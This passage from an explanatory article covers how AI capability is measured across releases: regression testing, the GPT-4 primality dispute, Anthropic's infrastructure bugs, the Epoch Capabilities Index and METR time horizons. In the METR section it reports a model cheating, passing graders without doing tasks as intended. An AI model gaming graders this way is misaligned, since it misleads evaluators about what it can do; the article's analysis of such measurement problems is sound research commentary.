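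The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models to find out why regressions happened. Under UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis was that the newer model fixated on one detail of the passage. Under EXAM, the diagnosis for 18.3% of the regressions was that the newer model reasoned soundly but then gave a rating that contradicted its reasoning. These results are rough, since the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand and Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models under study.

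A much smaller comparison is a reason not to read too much into such results. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They checked whether the correlations between questionnaires matched those among 2,058 real people. Llama 3.3, the newest of three Llama releases, did worst on all three measures. It got the direction of the correlation right for 10 of 14 pairs of questionnaires, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got 13.

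That is a difference of three pairs. Even if the newest release had lost three and gained none, all three changes would go the same way by chance one time in four. Lee and Wang fairly call the ranking "indicative only". Their result is a reason to test each new release on this task, but it's weak evidence that Llama 3.3 is worse at it.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known claim that a model had got worse in July 2023. The first version of their paper, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On one task, deciding whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with this result and called it a complete reversal.

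All 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores 0%, although neither can tell whether a number is prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, so it had seemed to improve. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task.

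The revised paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) added 500 composite numbers to the primality test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is about chance. The June version labeled roughly 99% of the numbers composite. The March version did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right.

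The two groups had chosen different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify many of the composites with small factors, though it did very badly on the rest.

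The rest of the drop fairly clearly arose because the June version mostly did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged about 4 characters, while the March version followed the instruction and averaged 638. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap disappeared.

Another task in the revised paper shows this more clearly. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version did worse only with the instruction, because it had stopped working through the steps when told to.

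Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the difference between capability and behaviour. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat for each update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and changes which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They made the same objection to a programming task on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse. The June version had started adding text around its code, so the output wouldn't run as it stood. The researchers counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

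The critics were right that none of this shows a loss of ability, though a failed prompt doesn't show that the ability survived either. To show that it did, someone has to find a prompt under which the June version does as well as the March version did. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were enough to bring the ability out. GPT-5 Mini's performance as a judge of search results looks similar, since it collapsed under one prompt and improved under the other.

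The distinction is less comforting to someone with working software, as the critics admitted. If a program expects a page of reasoning and gets "No", it breaks whether or not the model could have written the page.

### Faults that look like regressions

Items can also fail because of faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explained that three bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose worse outputs too often. Users had complained for weeks, and many suspected that the company was saving money. Anthropic denied this in a passage that Willison quotes, saying it never reduces quality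 because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude perform worse. The bugs came and went, and their effects differed across the kinds of hardware that run Claude. Privacy rules also limited how far engineers could look into the conversations users complained about. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bugs at first looked like normal variation.

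An evaluation can easily miss a bug that affects only some requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Suppose a model normally scores 75%, and a bug like this makes a quarter of its correct answers wrong on the requests it affects. An evaluation run in that hour would fall by 0.16 × 0.25 × 75 = 3 points, a drop the 500-item suite would fail to detect more often than not. For most of August, the bug affected what Anthropic called a small percentage of requests. At 1%, the score would fall by about 0.2 points, and an evaluation that happened to use unaffected servers would show no drop.

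Users could still notice such faults, because someone who gets broken code in the middle of a job sees that failure directly rather than as part of an average over 500 answers. An overall score is poorly suited to catching these faults, so an evaluator who wants to find them has to record which servers handled each request and compare results between servers.

### Deciding whether to upgrade

Software engineers have long used regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. A company that relies on a language model can do the same with a few hundred items from its own work, each with a checked answer. It should run the current release twice before trying the new one, to see how many items to expect to go from right to wrong without any upgrade.

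The usual threshold for significance is a poor guide to whether to upgrade. If switching is free and every item matters equally, the new release in the example is the better choice, even though its lead is less than 1.96 standard errors. But items rarely matter equally. With 40 gained and 25 lost, the upgrade does more harm than good once the average lost item matters more than 1.6 times as much as the average gained one. That ratio is easy to reach if customers already depend on the lost tasks and nobody yet relies on the gained ones.

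The 25 failures are worth reading before the company gives up on the new release. Many may have one cause, such as extra text around an answer, and a line in the prompt may fix them all. The company should then rerun the whole suite, because the new prompt could break something else, and test some fresh items, because the prompt was written to fix these 25. Rerunning only the failures would be misleading, because some will pass the second time by luck, just as some of the 40 gained items would fail if they were rerun.

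A few tasks may be so important that gains on other tasks can't make up for failures on them. It's reassuring if the new release passes all 100 of the company's critical items, but a release that fails almost 3% of such tasks would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty. The company might keep the old release for these tasks and use the new one for everything else.

The company can go back to the old release only while it is still available, and in 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its snapshots for just a few months. Even if the old release has become cheaper, going back would lose the 40 items that the new release gained in the example. Whatever the company decides, it should save the old release's answers along with the prompts and settings that produced them. Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside can run it, and those records are all that's left to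 compare the next release with.

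## Placing models from different years on one scale

Running two models on the same items works well when they were released a few months apart, but no single test suits models released several years apart. In scores collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the GPT-4 of March 2023 gets 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder. GPT-4's score on GSM8K leaves almost no room for later models to improve. The competition problems separate the two models but can't show how far apart they are, because GPT-4 scores close to zero, as does Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest model in its family, which gets 2%.

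A test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years, so a record covering a longer period has to combine several tests.

When an index replaces old tests without linking the new scores to the old ones, the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. In January 2026, the company Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its Intelligence Index with harder ones. The top score was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A chart of the top score would make it look as if the best models got much worse in January and still had not recovered ten months later.

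### Item response theory

Examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams. They usually solve it with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. NAEP bases its scores on a model of this kind.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one capability number per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Its formula is

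score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, two models with capabilities of 2 and 4 would get these scores:

| | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model with C = 4 | 98% | 73% |

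The models are 2 units apart in both columns, but their scores differ by 10 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the easy test results might mistake the better model for a minor update.

The slope depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The steeper test is better at telling similar models apart, but it saturates sooner.

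Strictly speaking, item response theory works with the answer to each question, but the ECI uses only the average score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose averages because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback they mention is that splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Averages also hide regressions on individual questions.

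### Joining two tests through a shared model

Suppose nobody knows how hard the two tests in the table are. Model P took only the easy one and scored 88%, and model R took only the hard one and scored 73%. Turning the formula around, with α still at 1, gives

C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))

P is therefore 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test, and R is 1 unit above the difficulty of the hard test. This isn't enough to tell which model is better.

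Another model, Q, took both tests and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Q is about 3 units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is about 3 units harder. R is then 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 units more capable than P, even though they never took the same test. Using models or items common to two tests to express their scores on one scale is called *linking*.

Small chance differences in score can distort a link through a nearly saturated test. If Q had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the tests would seem 3.5 units apart, and R's measured lead over P would be 2.5 units instead of 2, an increase of a quarter. On a 500-item test, two percentage points is about two standard errors, so a chance error that large would be unusual but not extraordinary.

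Real links can be even weaker. In Epoch AI's published scores for the three mathematics tests, five models took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second, so this link depends on the flat ends of both curves. The ECI fits all models and benchmarks together, so other tests also help link the two. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But few models score in the useful range on brand-new tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these tests are.

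The shared model also has to take both tests under comparable conditions. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but it takes other scores from benchmark creators and AI developers, who generally don't use the same harness for every model. If Q had a better harness on the hard test than R did, the hard test would look too easy and R would look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's page on the work, also called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lists infrastructure for like-for-like scores among the improvements still needed.

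Two indexes that use the same method may not be comparable if too few results link them. Anthropic calculates its own ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, few results connect these to the public data, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Choosing a zero point and a unit

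Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves each difference C − D the same, so the predicted scores don't change. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predictions unchanged.

The Celsius scale sets its zero and the size of its degree by assigning 0 to the freezing point of water and 100 to the boiling point. Epoch AI does the same for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, GPT-5 2.65 and GPT-4 1.60. The gap of 0.84 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equals 20 ECI points. GPT-4 is 0.21 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 5 ECI points, which gives it an ECI of about 125. The published value is now 126.2, based on newer data and a revised method.

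GPT-5 is therefore not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 150 °C is not 15% hotter than 130 °C. Differences in ECI are easier to interpret. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success, score/(1 − score), by e^(10α). This factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever the model started. In this sense, a step from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150, though that depends on the choice of curve.

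Equal gains on the ECI aren't necessarily equally useful. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Predictions about real work based on that relationship call for caution. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what models can do on actual research tasks.

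### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The table shows some of the models that had the highest ECI when they came out, with values from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
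| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best ECI rose by 36 points in a little over three years, with most of the rise coming after the first reasoning models in September 2024. Under the formula, a model at GPT-4's level should get about 2% on ARC-AGI and 18% on WeirdML, while one at Claude Fable 5's level should get 97% and 80%. Developers have since released stronger models, but those need enough benchmark results before they can have an ECI.

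The long rise is much more certain than the order of the leaders. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. But Claude 3 Opus is only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4, and Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Both gaps are tiny compared with the intervals. Models that took the same tests share some of the error, so a difference between them can be real even when their intervals overlap. Still, a 0.3-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024 and not a few months later.

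The intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty by definition. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, while GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5 on the scale, has an interval of 2.3 points. One likely reason is that any error in the size of a unit grows with distance from the two reference models. Another is that the newest models have saturated more of the tests.

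Values also change after publication because each edition re-estimates every model and benchmark. GPT-4's value differs by only half a point from an earlier edition, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 142.5 to 146.9. This narrowed its gap with GPT-5 from 7.5 points to 3.1, although neither model had changed. New results explain only part of the shift, because the earlier edition also listed a model's reasoning settings separately and used an older statistical method.

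Comparing two releases requires scores from the same edition. In the September 2026 edition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.2, a gain of 5.2 points over Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting Sonnet 4.5's score from an earlier edition would instead give a gain of 9.7 points, nearly twice as much.

### How many shared models a link needs

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits two links in the public record. It is a single-author preprint, so its numbers warrant more caution than those of a reviewed paper.

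One link joins two versions of the test suite that METR, a nonprofit, uses to measure time horizons. Seven models had results on both. If the new version had multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor, a line through the logarithms of the results would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, an eightfold increase on the old version corresponds to a twelvefold increase on the new one. A chart that switched versions and corrected only for a constant factor would therefore show progress speeding up at the switch, even if it hadn't.

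There is some evidence for this distortion, but it is weak because the interval comes close to 1. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one of the seven models is left out, so no single model is responsible. Costa's method treats the old results as exact. Random errors in them would tend to lower the slope, so the real distortion could be larger.

With so few models, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the distortion is about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 common systems, depending on the link, assuming the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing data. Evaluators could probably use fewer if they chose models from across the whole range, because widely spaced points determine the slope of a line more precisely than clustered ones.

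The second link joins MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope depends on how the analyst expresses the scores. It is 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds, which the ECI formula uses, but 1.31 with percentages and 1.98 with the logarithms of the percentages. The 0.98 offers limited reassurance, because a comparison of only six models would almost always miss a distortion of a few per cent. MMLU-Pro also uses different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

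Evaluators can create more links by running old models on new tests. Models with published weights are ideal for this because their developers can't withdraw them, but none of the 35 such models in Costa's sample had a METR result. METR supplied 52 of the sample's 71 quantitative results. A flaw in one METR suite could therefore affect most of the record, and there is little independent data to reveal it.

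### Whether one number is enough

Even perfect links wouldn't justify giving each model a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability can't really be reduced to one, and say they used a single score for simplicity. The method works fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But it predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

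Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern in such misses with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, as one would expect of general capability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they did well on tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps, and lower if they did well on visual tasks and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

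This result is tentative, partly because many models lacked scores on many tests. The analysis filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. But the pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming, and it is relevant to why a single number can summarize performance on many tests. One possible explanation is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. Another is that many separate abilities rise together because developers invest in improving each of them. A higher ECI would be good evidence about performance on untested tasks under the first explanation, but much weaker evidence under the second. Benchmark scores look almost the same either way, though Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second.

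Anyone tracking a single field can use a narrower version of the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or programming scores alone. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude were better at programming and worse at mathematics than their general score implied, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general score in mathematics. These versions can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method makes every field rise at the same overall pace.

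Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to measure cybersecurity because the general ECI contains almost none on that subject. A rise in the general ECI is therefore only indirect evidence about hacking ability, one of the capabilities that matter most in screening.

People fit on the scale even less well than models do. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score for an average person can't reproduce both results. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the statistical model to four abilities (fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering) and added nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. The best models ranked above every human level on scientific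 knowledge and reasoning, but on fluid intelligence they were probably above average people and below experts.

The extended model was much better than a one-number version at predicting held-out scores, but it had very little data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. People ranked ahead on legacy question answering mainly because nobody had run the newest models on those old tests. Four of the ten runs also gave noticeably different estimates of the human levels.

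The four-ability model didn't produce a single answer from the data alone, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family is probably better than the last. Strong data can outweigh the second assumption, but when a new release has only a few scores, part of its measured improvement may come from the assumption.

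## Measuring progress by how long tasks take people

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. The nonprofit METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR can only use tasks that somebody has timed, while the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need human times.

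### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that a program can grade. The first version had 170. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, and 97, from the HCAST collection, take between about a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are AI research tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a task that takes a programmer about eight hours, writing new code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

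METR then pays engineers to do the tasks and times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary mean would. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary mean is 70. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks in the later, larger suite, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

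Next, each model attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and the same grader. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shape that the ECI also uses, to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For a model with h = 240 minutes and β = 0.6, the curve gives these values:

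| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so

log₂ t = log₂ 240 − 1.39/0.6 ≈ 7.91 − 2.31 = 5.60

and t is about 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found for real models when they introduced the method. At 99%, the horizon would be little more than a minute. That figure depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve, but someone who needs near-perfect reliability clearly shouldn't plan around the four hours.

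The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. METR ignores how long the model takes, which may be a few minutes. The 50% is an average across tasks, and to a large extent a model can do some four-hour tasks and not others, so a second try will often not help. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances given by the curve, the figure would have been about 60%.

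### From 50 minutes to at least 16 hours

In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, around 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have grown faster in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed the software that runs the tests. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their harness, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 60, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the new software.

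On the new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 had 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320. How fast that is depends a great deal on where the trend line starts:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
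| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top two rows closely match, so the new tasks barely changed the long-run trend. The fast rate in the last row is based on a short period and on the models METR measures least precisely.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it applied regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from producing extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. It matters more for single models than for the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so spread over two years it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

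In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new results, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The model's 80% horizon, about 4 hours according to Naam, was still usable because the suite has many tasks in that shorter range.

The next problem was cheating, which here means passing the grader without doing the task as intended. METR reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves 30 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 50. With β still at 0.6, these are the possible horizons:

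| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 37.5% | 4.4 hours |
| Count as failures | 30% | 3 hours |

When a model cheats on some tasks, counting those runs as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures is too strict if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't.

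### Too few long tasks

Fitting the curve requires both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is very little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range is almost four doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at 89 days per doubling.

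METR's own staff have been blunt about this. David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (His 14.5 hours is presumably the value from before the March correction.)

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than its predecessors but that nobody can tell by how much, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. That seems right, because when two models are tested on the same tasks, we can be more certain which is better than how large the difference is.

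*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, gives the counts behind the uncertainty. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The essay also mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons would naively suggest. These jobs were very well specified, so they don't show that models can do most work of that length.

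Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to push up. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so succeeding at one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of those tasks were hacking puzzles or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly aimed its Codex models at such skills. The essay raises the concern that developers have commercial reasons to improve their models at these tasks, so the horizon may rise faster than ability at other work. It doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart.

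The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it would have to do, but this is expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some might fail and give no completion time. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

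### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to automating AI research, and reported a second capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. They estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year.

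That is slower than the 89-day doubling since 2024 in Time Horizon 1.1 and much faster than the seven-month doubling in the 2025 paper. Because the tasks and the models have both changed, the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown since January. But the result makes it less likely that the fast growth in the earlier suite came only from a few tasks near its upper end.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Estimated times are weaker evidence than measured ones. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the newest models' time horizons will be overstated, and progress will look faster than it is.

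METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Good evaluations are hard to invent, so the first result is difficult to interpret without knowing how often METR's researchers would find a human contractor's design useful. The second result is a clearer sign of a weakness because it compares models directly with people.

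Models may lag on such work because developers improve them partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may disagree about it. The tasks in METR's original suite all had automatic graders, so its trend describes the kind of work on which this training helps most. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the claim that GPT-4 had got worse, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

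The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks progress in cybersecurity in a similar way, measuring hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it has since revised this to a faster pace. These results offer some independent support for METR's finding of rapid growth. But hacking tasks, like METR's, usually have a clear test of success, so the results can't show whether models improve as quickly at work that a program can't grade.

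### Who timed the tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to nearly every part of the original measurement, and most strongly to the human times. METR recruited the engineers it timed on HCAST tasks primarily through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers this sample of people far too small and far too narrow to show how long a task takes software engineers in general.

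Witkin also criticises how METR paid the people it timed. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly increased their hourly earnings, but bonuses for success and speed could outweigh this. Under the rules Witkin describes, an engineer earning $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average would get a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. An extra hour of work would bring in $75. Someone with a fair chance of being fastest therefore had good reason to hurry, while someone with no chance could still gain by taking longer, so it is unclear whether the payments made the measured times too long or too short.

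Errors in the human times can change the horizons without changing the doubling time. If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also twice what it should be, but the number of months between doublings stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up and keeps its slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this with METR's data in a pseudonymous blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The original analysis treats each human time as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

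METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, but people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished. Leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is, which understates the horizon of a model that solves it. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin suspects that the hourly pay caused an error in the opposite direction.

The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, so the newest models' horizons would be too short and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

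Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance is therefore too strong. His criticism is a good reason to distrust a statement such as "this model can do four-hour tasks", but it mostly gives much less reason to distrust the rate of growth. One of his points does cast doubt on that rate: about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. If newer models have seen more of them, the trend would be too steep.

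### Test tasks and work inside a company

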